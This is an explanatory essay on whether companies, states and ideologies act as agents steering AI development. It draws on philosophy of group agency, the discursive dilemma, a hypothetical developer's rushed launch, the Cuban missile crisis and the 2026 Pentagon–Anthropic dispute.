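# Whether institutions and ideologies act as agents steering AI development

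## What would it mean for an institution or an idea to steer AI development?

To ask who or what steers the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is to ask how much its course depends on particular people, organisations and beliefs. News reports often say that China wants to lead in AI, that OpenAI has changed its strategy, or that a race is forcing everyone to hurry. Read literally, these sentences give aims to things that are not people. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether a company or a state can really want something, or whether such talk is shorthand for what particular people do. The disagreement matters in practice because someone who hopes to redirect AI has to know whether to persuade a chief executive, rewrite a company's rules, argue against an idea or arrange a bargain between rivals.

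Frontier models are AI systems at or near the most capable level of their day, and only a few companies, called frontier developers, train them. Researchers choose a model's design and training data. Engineers run the training on many thousands of specialised chips, often for months, while software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its data well. The developer then trains the model further to make it useful and well behaved, and tests it. Executives set the budget and the release date. Investors provide the money, chip suppliers such as Nvidia decide whose orders to fill first, and governments write rules on safety and chip exports. Some governments also test models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, for example, examines unreleased models for dangerous capabilities (Fourie, 2026, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*). None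 of these parties can make a frontier model alone, but several can delay one.

### Three tests of agency

An agent is something that represents its situation, has goals and acts to achieve them. A group agent is an organised collective that itself meets those conditions. The literature offers three tests for applying these definitions, and they give conflicting results even when the cases are as simple as a thermostat, a river and a person.

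In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict a thing's behaviour. The first is to work from its physical make-up. The second is to assume that it works as its designer intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. On this interpretive test, anything is an agent if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and there is no further fact about whether it is one.

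A person easily passes this test. Dennett imagines someone who overhears one side of a phone call and gathers that a spouse is on the way home with the boss and will pick up some wine. The listener can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. A Martian who used only physics would have to compute every turn and near-collision of the journey to predict the same thing. The thermostat barely passes, because an engineer who knows the wiring gains nothing by saying that it turned off the boiler because it believed the room was warm enough. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett attributes the difference to the variety of behaviour that a goal can explain. The thermostat has one cue and one switch, whereas an animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues, and a purely physiological description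 would probably miss what those behaviours have in common.

People say that a river seeks the sea, and an electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to ground. Such talk works a little, but gravity and a map of the slopes already give every prediction that the river's supposed desires would. Dennett warns of the same problem with a lectern, which we could say believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that and chose the desire to fit. A good deal of talk about what "the race" wants has this weakness, because a desire that a writer infers from the outcome predicts nothing.

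The philosopher List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, treats success on Dennett's test as good evidence of agency, but not as what makes something an agent. In his view, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get some meets all three conditions. A river fails the first two, because nothing in it encodes where the sea is or that the water should get there. The thermostat is again hard to classify. Its sensor tracks the temperature, its dial holds a target and its switch acts, so on a generous reading it meets all three. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) classes it as merely reactive, with no model of its own, because the relevant physics is only implicit in its design.

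The causal test comes closest to an experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Its example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can go left or right. Because of ice, the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1, the odds swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts going left once it learns of the change. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe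 were wider.

People pass the test, provided that somebody tells them what has changed. A thermostat on its own fails, because if the heater were converted into a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its designers* as an agent, since the designers would have built it differently had they known about the conversion. A river also fails, although it can look adaptive when it finds a way round a dam. Water runs downhill whether the slope ends at the sea or in a desert basin where it dries up, so the outcome doesn't affect the river's course. A firm does better, since it would probably set a different price if it found out that customers had become more sensitive to price.

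Whether the thermostat counts as an agent therefore depends on where one draws its boundary, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency in general depends on such choices. An observer has to decide what belongs to the system, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The first decision is not obvious for an AI company, since "OpenAI" might mean the staff, the staff and the board, or both of these plus the investors and cloud suppliers they depend on. If the boundary is narrow, the company could look like a thermostat set by outsiders, whom a wider boundary would include. This does not make agency a matter of taste. Dennett answered a similar worry by saying that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

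Other researchers use a lower threshold for agency, or none. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and they include organisations and governments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It seems sensible to grade companies and states too, since they may well act as agents on some matters but be incoherent on others.

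### Steering, causing and control

To steer an outcome is to move it towards an aim and correct its course when it drifts. Pettit, who developed the theory of group agents with List, holds that any agent must be able to do this. It must register the particulars of each situation and adjust its behaviour to them as it acts, so as to reach its goal. Something can cause an outcome without this ability. A fire at a chip factory can delay a model by three months, but it doesn't steer the model's development, because it would do nothing to restore the delay if the company found other chips.

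Outside pressure can also drive what a company does. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. The wall does something, in a sense, but the wrecking ball causes the motion. A developer that cuts its testing short because its lenders would otherwise withdraw is somewhere between the bird and the wall.

Control is a separate problem, because the person with the right to decide may not be the person who decides. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A board with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive has formal authority, but real authority belongs to whoever can make a decision hold in practice, whatever the law says. Aghion and Tirole trace real authority to information.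 For example, a board that learns everything it knows about a model from the chief executive will tend to approve what the chief executive proposes. A board's past behaviour is a poor guide to its real authority, because a board that has never dismissed anybody may be powerless or may have had no wish to dismiss anyone. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the general point that outside constraints can stop a system from doing what it has the capacity to do.

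Counterfactual influence is how different the outcome would have been without a given person, institution or idea. It is easily confused with steering, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a helmsman brings a ship safely into harbour while a second, just as skilled and with the same orders, stands by. The first steers, correcting for every gust, but has little counterfactual influence because the second would have done much the same. The factory fire has a large effect on the date but no aim.

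### Four rival answers

One view is that a fairly small number of executives, researchers, investors and officials steer AI development, and that the names of institutions are shorthand for these individuals. Fourie traces the philosophical version of this view to Velasquez, who argued in 1983 that actions always originate in a company's members, while the company carries out and shapes their intentions.

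Velasquez was opposing the view that organisations steer. French had argued in 1979 that a company's organisation chart and decision rules combine the acts of separate people into a decision of the company's own. List defends a descendant of that view for firms and states, on the ground that social scientists cannot explain what these bodies do without treating them as goal-directed. Pedestrians who happen to share a street do not qualify. (Formal proofs that a group's attitudes can differ from its members' strengthen the case.)

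Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, made this second answer measurable. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen gained from pollution at home and lost from pollution worldwide, and each country chose its pollution level by a voting rule. The researchers then shifted the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent with one set of preferences. When the median vote decided, this reduced the prediction error by 88.6% compared with a forecast that nothing would change. Under a more elaborate rule, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, it reduced the error by 95.0%. When a randomly drawn citizen decided for each country, the single-agent model did 9.3% worse than the no-change forecast.

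Part of that failure comes from the lottery, which no single forecast could capture, and the simulation is a deliberately simple proof of concept. Still, the countries' citizens were purposeful under every rule, and the rule determined whether treating the country as a unit helped with forecasting. In the lottery world, a forecaster would want to know who had won the draw, as one would expect from the first answer.

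A third answer is that ideas steer AI development. An ideology or a shared expectation spreads from person to person and pushes decisions in many organisations in the same direction. Hardly anyone denies that ideas have such effects, but the stronger claim is that an idea also corrects course, and it is not obvious which part of an idea would detect a deviation and adjust to it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that parts which never respond to their surroundings cannot form an agent in any interesting sense. This result does not rule out an agent made up of an idea's believers, because believers do respond to their surroundings.

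Lastly, perhaps nothing steers AI development. On this account, each company and state is an agent that reacts sensibly to the others, but the industry they make up is less like an agent, because it follows a path that nobody chose and nobody corrects. The result can be a coordination failure, in which each party acts sensibly on its own and all of them end up worse off than if they had coordinated.

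### One early launch, explained four ways

Suppose a frontier AI developer called Alder tells its staff that a new model will come out in June. The model comes out in April instead, without eight weeks of its planned testing.

Perhaps the chief executive wanted the earlier launch. A funding round closes in May, a launch would impress the investors, and the head of testing lost the argument. We can test this explanation by imagining someone else in the same position. If the chief executive had fallen ill in February and the deputy, facing the same investors and rivals, had kept to the June date, then an individual was steering.

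But the deputy might also have picked April. Alder has spring sales targets, and most members of its launch committee answer for revenue, so the company might choose April under any chief executive, even one who privately preferred June. An outsider could then forecast the date from the targets and the committee's rules without knowing who was in charge. Giving the head of testing a veto would delay the launch even if all the people stayed the same. An organisation that really steers should also respond to a change in consequences. If Alder's largest customer announced that it would buy only a fully tested model, such an organisation should move the launch to June.

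Suppose that companies with different committees also launch early, and that their staff share a conviction that whoever first builds very powerful AI will shape the century, so every week counts. If, among companies in similar market positions, only those full of believers hurried, even at a loss, this would show that the idea causes early launches. Steering would require more. For example, if a regulator blocked early launches, believers in several companies would switch to other ways of going faster without any manager telling them to. Even then, it might be simpler to say that the believers are each steering independently.

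It is also possible that nobody wanted an April launch. Alder moved to stay ahead of a rival that had planned to launch in May, and the rival had picked May only because of a rumour that Alder might move. Replacing Alder's chief executive or committee would then change little, since any company in its place would do the same. Removing the rival would return Alder to a June launch, but this doesn't settle the matter, because an organisation that steers would also respond to a rival's disappearance. A better test is how Alder reacts if a government offers to hold every developer to June. Alder will lobby against the offer if it wanted an early launch for its own sake, but if it was only keeping up, both it and its rival will accept with relief.

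More than one of these accounts can be true, each for a different outcome. Alder's chief executive might decide which month a model launches but have almost no influence on whether anyone builds such models this decade. A claim that somebody steers AI development is therefore incomplete without a specific outcome.

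## Can a company have goals that its members do not share?

One explanation of Alder's early launch was that the company itself chose April and would have done so under any chief executive. This is more than shorthand for its members' choices only if Alder has judgements or goals that differ from theirs. Ordinary voting can produce such a difference, even when every voter is honest and consistent.

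### Three directors and a launch

Suppose Alder's board has three directors, Ames, Brook and Carr. They agree that Alder should launch its new model if and only if the model is safe and a rival is about to launch, but they disagree about the facts.

| | Is the model safe? | Is a rival about to launch? | Should Alder launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | yes | yes | yes |
| Brook | yes | no | no |
| Carr | no | yes | no |
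| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each director's are consistent. Most directors think the model is safe, most think a rival is about to launch, and most oppose launching, which the first two answers together require. If the directors vote directly on launching, the proposal fails two to one. If they must instead vote on the two conditions and do whatever the results require, each condition passes two to one and Alder launches, even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

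Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that it can arise wherever a group votes on connected questions, and called it the discursive dilemma. A group that follows the majority on every question risks contradicting itself, and to avoid that risk it must be willing to overrule the majority on at least one of them. Alder's board could keep its vote against launching and reverse one of its findings instead, but its minutes would then record that the model is unsafe, or that no rival is close, when most of the directors believe the opposite.

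When a decision depends on three conditions, a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members holds. This rules out the reply that the group has only adopted one member's views, as the board might be said to have adopted those of Ames, who answered yes to everything. List and Pettit describe a company whose employees own it and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers doubts a different condition and accepts the other two. Each condition therefore passes by two votes to one, and a company that follows these votes gives up the pay rise, although every worker thinks it should not.

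A group usually votes on the conditions and the conclusion at different times, so its earlier decisions limit its later ones. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. By September, when it considers the rest of the budget, it may have partly committed itself to spending cuts that most of its members oppose. An AI developer that has promised its investors a new model every year and its staff a minimum period of testing could similarly end up with a budget that no majority wanted.

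### Why no better voting rule removes the problem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble does not come from some peculiarity of majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "both P and Q" and "not both P and Q". Each person's judgements are complete (the person accepts either a proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts whatever follows, among the propositions under discussion). A voting rule takes everyone's judgements and returns a set of judgements for the group. No rule can guarantee that the group's judgements are also complete, consistent and deductively closed if it meets these conditions:

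- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of rational individual judgements.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- Systematicity: the rule treats every proposition in the same way, so if the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.

Alder's board shows why. "The model is safe" and "a rival is about to launch" each have two supporters, and so does "these are not both true", which Brook and Carr support. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the board has to accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the board rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that both conditions hold, which implies that the model is safe, a statement it has rejected. A similar pattern of views causes the same problem on any larger board with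 an odd number of members. On a board with an even number, equal support for "both" and "not both" is enough.

To be consistent in every case, a group therefore has to give something up, and that choice affects whose judgement it ends up with. It can drop universal domain if its members' views happen to line up. Suppose the directors can sit in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. Majority voting is then consistent, and with an odd number of directors the result always matches the middle director's views. A group can also drop anonymity and let one person decide. In both cases the company's judgements are those of a particular person, and an outsider loses little by talking about that person instead.

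A group can also drop completeness and act only on what nearly everybody accepts. With k propositions, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k to accept each one guarantees consistency. Alder's board is voting on three ("safe", "rival" and "both"), so more than two-thirds must agree. That means all three directors, or seven on a board of nine. List and Pettit expect that a group with such a demanding rule would usually get nothing done.

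In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit prefer to drop systematicity. The group votes on some propositions, treats them as premises, and derives its other judgements from them. Alder launches under this rule. List and Pettit conclude more broadly that, to remain consistent, a group must sometimes depart from what most of its members think.

However, it is not always obvious which propositions should be the premises. Ames may reason from the two conditions to the launch, whereas Carr may be surer that a launch would be a mistake than about either condition, and reason from that to the conditions. Whoever writes the agenda could therefore settle whether Alder launches. Directors can also manipulate the procedure. Brook, who thinks the model is safe but opposes the launch, could prevent it by voting that the model is unsafe. *Group Agency* calls for organisations that can withstand such strategic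 behaviour, but real boards may often avoid the dilemma because somebody votes insincerely or persuades a colleague before the meeting.

### How a company can have its own reasons

Most of what a company does is never put to a board vote. French's account covers more of it because it includes the whole organisation chart and the company's decision rules, which he together called the corporate internal decision structure. Under these rules, a decision is the company's own if it went through the right procedure and fits the company's policies. If an engineer at Alder releases a model without permission, the release is the engineer's act, but it would be Alder's if the launch committee had approved it. The committee's members may have voted yes to earn a bonus or to please the chief executive. But if Alder's policy is to win business customers and the launch carries out that policy, then winning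 customers is the company's reason for the launch, even if no member cares about it.

French distinguished organisations of this kind from mere collections of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005, revised 2022), he looked for procedures for selecting a course of action, enforced standards of conduct that are stricter than those outside the organisation, and defined roles that carry powers. An AI developer has all of these, while "the AI industry" has very little of any. The weakness of the account is that an organisation chart may not match how people really make decisions. For example, Alder's two founders might settle everything over dinner.

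In his review of *Group Agency* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Raimo Tuomela adds a psychological route to the same result. A member of a group can ask "What should I do, given what I expect of the others?" or "What should we do as a group?", and in some situations the two questions lead to different behaviour. An engineer who would privately like AI to advance more slowly might ask the second question at work and produce an excellent plan for going faster. If many of the staff do this, a company could pursue a goal that hardly any of them personally hold, even without a voting paradox.

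### The objection that there are only people

Individualists think all this can be described without attributing a mind to the company. The sociologist Max Weber denied that groups can think or form intentions, and held that we cannot distinguish truly collective action from many people doing the same thing. Some recent critics add that a mind requires consciousness, which companies presumably lack.

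The philosopher Kirk Ludwig developed the objection for companies in particular. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, Ludwig (2017) responds to the common argument that a company must be separate from its staff because it keeps its aims while generations of staff come and go. His answer relies on status functions, a concept the philosopher John Searle made well known. A status function is a function that something has only because people collectively accept that it does, as with a banknote. For Ludwig, a job in an institution is a status function that its holder carries out partly by acting intentionally in that role. Alder's head of testing can hold back a model because colleagues accept that the person in that job has this power, and uses it by deliberately saying no. When the head of testing leaves, somebody else takes over the role. Searle similarly held that intentions of the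 form "we intend" exist only in the heads of individuals.

The launch is easy to retell in this way, with no mind involved beyond those of Ames, Brook and Carr. Each accepted a rule, voted, and went along with the result because they had accepted the rule. Tuomela raises a related doubt about how independent such a group is, since its members, or at least some individuals, chose the decision procedure.

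List and Pettit can agree with most of this. They deny that a group contains anything besides its members, and they hold that the members' attitudes fix the group's attitudes, so the group's attitudes cannot change unless something changes among the members. But they argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that, in general, a rational group's judgement on a proposition cannot depend only on what its members think about that proposition.

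Suppose, in the same example, that Carr learns the rival has postponed its launch and now thinks that neither condition holds. Carr still opposes launching, so the directors remain split two to one against it. But only Ames now believes that a rival is about to launch, so that condition fails and the board decides to wait. The board launched in the first case and waits in the second, although each director's opinion about launching is the same in both. Someone who knew all the directors' views and the voting rule could have predicted both decisions, but a poll on whether to launch would not have been enough to predict either.

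The disagreement is therefore narrower than the slogans suggest. Both sides can accept that there are only people and the rules they follow, and still disagree about whether the resulting pattern should be called an agent. The pattern matters in practice whatever it is called. A campaigner who wants to stop Alder's launch would achieve nothing by persuading Brook and Carr that launching is a bad idea, since they already think so. It would be better to persuade Brook that the model is unsafe, or to persuade the board to vote on the launch directly.

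A more serious gap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that List and Pettit never explain how a group controls its actions over and above its members, and argue only that the puzzle is no worse for groups than for individuals. They do suggest that a group and its members can both be in control, in different ways. When water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, particular molecules break it, but the heat made it nearly certain that some molecules would. Alder's sales targets might similarly make an early launch nearly certain, while particular people approve it. But heat doesn't steer anything, so this explanation is incomplete. The philosopher Kenneth Silver proposed in 2022 that a group needs to be sensitive to reasons and able to act on them. This comes closer to steering, because a company that is sensitive to reasons would change its targets once they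 stopped serving its aims.

### Are companies already artificial intelligences?

The computer scientist Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, thought that people had built artificial intelligence long before computers, by making agents out of rules and employees. A leading AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Kuipers argued that a company does this and also reasons about how to reach its goals. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most of it is in the minds and skills of its staff. Some of its reasoning takes place in business procedures, and some begins with one person's decision, which others then check against the company's priorities.

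Kuipers's best example is Apple, which forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. This shows that Apple and Jobs were not the same agent, but it is weaker evidence that Apple was anything more than the managers who defeated him. Kuipers grants that one could see the affair as office politics, but he thinks the politics was how the company reached a decision, much as competing signals between neurons can settle what a brain does.

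The novelist Charles Stross popularised a gloomier version of the comparison in a December 2017 talk, *Dude, you broke the Future!* Boing Boing (2017) reported that Stross sees companies as "slow AIs" that people designed to pursue one kind of growth above every moral consideration. He suspects that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are really afraid of the businesses they nominally control. Boing Boing also attributes the "slow AI" view to the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, recounts how Stross likened companies to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that sacrifices everything else to making paperclips.

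This description partly fits a company, which is artificial, can outlive its founders, and may pursue a number long after it has stopped measuring anything worthwhile. But it is an exaggeration to say that a company has a single goal, even in law. Kuipers discusses a 1919 American court ruling that a business exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, and a 2010 Delaware decision against the directors of Craigslist, who had protected the company's culture at a shareholder's expense. He concludes that directors may still consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests, which leaves a lot for people to interpret.

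Companies also differ from software in speed, as the word "slow" implies. As long as people make a company's decisions, it can't act faster than they can read, meet and agree, while software can run day and night in thousands of copies. This slowness gives courts, journalists and regulators time to notice what a company is doing and object. Companies are also harder to copy. Registering a new one is easy, but reproducing the skills of an existing one is hard, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI model exactly.

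The comparison is weakest for the staff. Kuipers likens people in a company to the cells of a body, but employees, unlike cells, follow the news and can get job offers from competitors. A company whose knowledge is mostly in its employees' heads needs them to keep working and cooperating. They can refuse an instruction, warn the public or resign, and a paperclip maximiser has no parts that could do the same. Kuipers also thinks that a company itself has no conscience or imagination. If he is right, it depends on its members for both, which gives them some influence over what it does.

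### How far a frontier developer passes

A frontier developer gets a mixed result on the three tests of agency. It does well on Dennett's interpretive test in broad matters. An outsider who assumes that the company wants to stay at the frontier can predict that it will look for more chips, hire researchers from its rivals and oppose rules that would hold back only itself, and that it will try another route if one of these closes. This variety of behaviour separates an animal from a thermostat, and predicting it from each employee's views would be very laborious. The assumption helps less with questions that divide the company, such as whether to delay a model for another month of testing. For those questions, it is more useful to know who is on the committee and how it votes.

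On List's test, a developer has representations and goals in its evaluation reports, sales forecasts, budgets and mission statement, and it employs people to act on them. It is more likely to fail the test by combining them inconsistently. If its safety policy requires waiting for test results and its sales plan requires going ahead without them, its decision may depend on which department meets first. People are inconsistent too, so a few contradictions do not disqualify a company, but it would be a poor agent if nobody had the job of finding and resolving them.

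To apply the causal test, we check whether the company would behave differently if its actions had different effects. It probably would if it measured those effects. If cheaper subscriptions stopped attracting customers, the sales team would notice within weeks and try something else. But if the company's models began to damage schools in a country where it has no office, it would carry on as before, even if some employees read about the damage, unless the news reached somebody with both the authority and a reason to act.

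A company can also pass all three tests without adding much to the explanation. Kuipers notes that a tiny company's agency is practically the same as its creators', and this could also be true of a large developer whose founder can overrule everyone else. Where no single person can do so, a frontier developer is a fairly convincing agent in raising money, hiring and launching products, because results come back quickly and someone is responsible for responding to them. It is a much less convincing agent when it comes to AI's long-term effects on the world, which its mission statement may mention but no department can measure within a quarter.

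## Does a state act as one player in AI?

People speak of states as single actors even more readily than they do of companies, although a state has far more members and its departments often answer to different laws and voters. Much of the argument about AI policy in 2026 rests on the claims that the United States must stay ahead and that China will not slow down. Both claims treat a country as a unitary actor, meaning one decision-maker with one set of goals.

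### The state as a person

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of how a crowd can become one actor. Each person agrees with every other to let one man or one assembly act for them all, and to accept that ruler's acts as their own. For Hobbes, the crowd is then a single person, but only because a single representative acts for it. He had lived through the English Civil War and thought a country would fall apart if rival bodies shared its sovereign powers. On his account, a state is not clearly one person if a president, a minister and a judge all act for it and contradict one another.

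The political scientist Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, argues that states really do have goals. Scholars of international relations constantly write about what states believe and want, but if pressed, most say that this is a useful fiction and that only individuals have beliefs. Wendt replies that if theories that give states goals explain world politics well, it would be a miracle if those goals referred to nothing real. But he thinks that if everything is ultimately physical, states cannot be conscious and at most resemble a beehive.

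Wendt collects several reasons why talk about individuals cannot simply replace talk about states. Reducing a state to its citizens still presupposes the state, since nobody can be a citizen without one. The American intention to invade Iraq did not depend much on which Americans held it. No individual can impose sanctions or wage a war alone. Ludwig's account of roles partly answers the last point, because an official who signs a sanctions order acts as an individual whose signed orders other people have agreed to obey.

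Another critic, Colin Wight, accepted that a state is more than its members, but held that its intentions are no more than its members' intentions. Patrick Jackson argued that something is a person only because social practices treat it as one. Wendt replies that medieval courts put animals on trial, but the animals still could not understand the charges. Wendt does share the political worry that if states are persons, someone may claim rights on a state's behalf against the people who live in it. Such claims have helped to justify fascism and war.

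The miracle argument depends on accurate predictions, and their accuracy may vary from one decision to another, as it did between voting rules in the pollution simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues. One way to check is to see how much of a particular decision can be explained by treating the state as a single actor.

### Three explanations of one blockade

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) explained the American response three times, each with a different model of government.

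The rational policy model treats a nation as one person choosing the best means to an end. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers considered doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike and a blockade. The blockade was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an attack. It also left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and any clash would take place in the Caribbean, where the American navy was far stronger. Analysts who use this model assume that a nation's action served a goal, and they infer the goal from the action. Allison calls this a productive shorthand, but an ingenious writer can find a suitable goal for almost anything, as Dennett's lectern example shows.

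Under the organisational process model, a government is a loose alliance of large organisations that follow routines, which its leaders can disturb but hardly control. This model explains a good deal about the timing of the missiles' discovery. On 4 October a committee ordered a flight over western Cuba, where analysts suspected missiles. The plane did not bring back photographs until 14 October, partly because the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) were arguing over who should fly it. They settled on Air Force pilots in CIA planes, which the pilots then had to learn to fly. Kennedy afterwards speculated that the government would probably have chosen less prudently if the pictures had come a week later.

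Routine also removed an option that Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured, a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force already had plans for dealing with Castro, and it proposed a huge bombardment. It ruled out a smaller strike on the grounds that the missiles were mobile. In the second week of the crisis, when the blockade was already in place, civilian experts worked out that moving the missiles would take six days, and the surgical strike became a real option again.

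In the bureaucratic politics model, individual officials bargain with one another, and their views depend heavily on the jobs they hold. Republicans had made Cuba a leading issue in the 1962 congressional elections, so Kennedy publicly denied that there were offensive weapons on the island and promised to act if any appeared. John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected that Soviet missiles were coming and sent his deputy four telegrams about it in September while on his honeymoon. The deputy knew that Kennedy had received the idea coolly and was reluctant to pass the telegrams on. When photographs showed the missiles, Kennedy's reaction to Khrushchev's move was "He can't do that to me!" Because he had publicly promised to act, doing nothing would have hurt Kennedy far more than the country.

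These explanations compete less than they seem to, since they mostly answer different questions: why a blockade was attractive, why the crisis began when it did, and why the president could not ignore the missiles. But in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis and concluded that it neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the original edition's conceptual problems. The bureaucratic model also has a version of the lectern problem, because with enough officials and motives one can explain any outcome afterwards. The model therefore needs detailed evidence about what each official wanted.

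### The United States in 2026

President Trump's statements about AI risk changed a good deal during the autumn. On 14 September, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Several heads of AI companies had just called for slower progress, and he replied that the US was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. By early November, Reuters reported, he had told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

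The rational policy model explains this surprisingly well. If the US wants to stay ahead of China and has become somewhat more worried about accidents, it should accept the precautions that barely slow it down and reject the rest, which is roughly what Trump said in November. The model doesn't determine which precautions those are, and Americans disagree about them. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reported that Kamala Harris, whom Trump defeated in the 2024 election, was calling for federal oversight and international agreements, while Barack Obama wanted the public to have a say. A different election result could well have produced different rules, though perhaps not a different attitude to China leading in AI.

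The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is harder to reconcile with the view that a state acts as one player. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, had always used it under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that the Pentagon's own security agency still gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

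On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

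The district judge, Rita Lin, thought it inconsistent to threaten to treat the same company as both essential and dangerous. That inconsistency counts against the claim that officials really feared sabotage. It is weaker evidence against the idea of a single player, because a shrewd negotiator might make both threats to win the same contract term and to warn other suppliers. The actions of different parts of the government are better evidence of division. The Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March, three days after the public ban. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which came after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. One of Hegseth's under secretaries kept emailing Amodei until 4 March, and after the ban the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and saying "we are very close here". In August, according to the judge, the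 government was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

Routines explain only part of this. The organisational process model holds that tomorrow usually resembles today, so an agency that had just cleared a supplier should have kept it. The model better explains what happened after the break. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", with a limit of 180 days. For up to six months, the military could therefore keep using software that its own head had called a significant risk. The break itself is easier to explain by the actions of a few people. In January, Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, which turned a tolerated compromise with one company into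 an exception to the secretary's own rule. Both sides then argued in public, which made it harder for either to back down.

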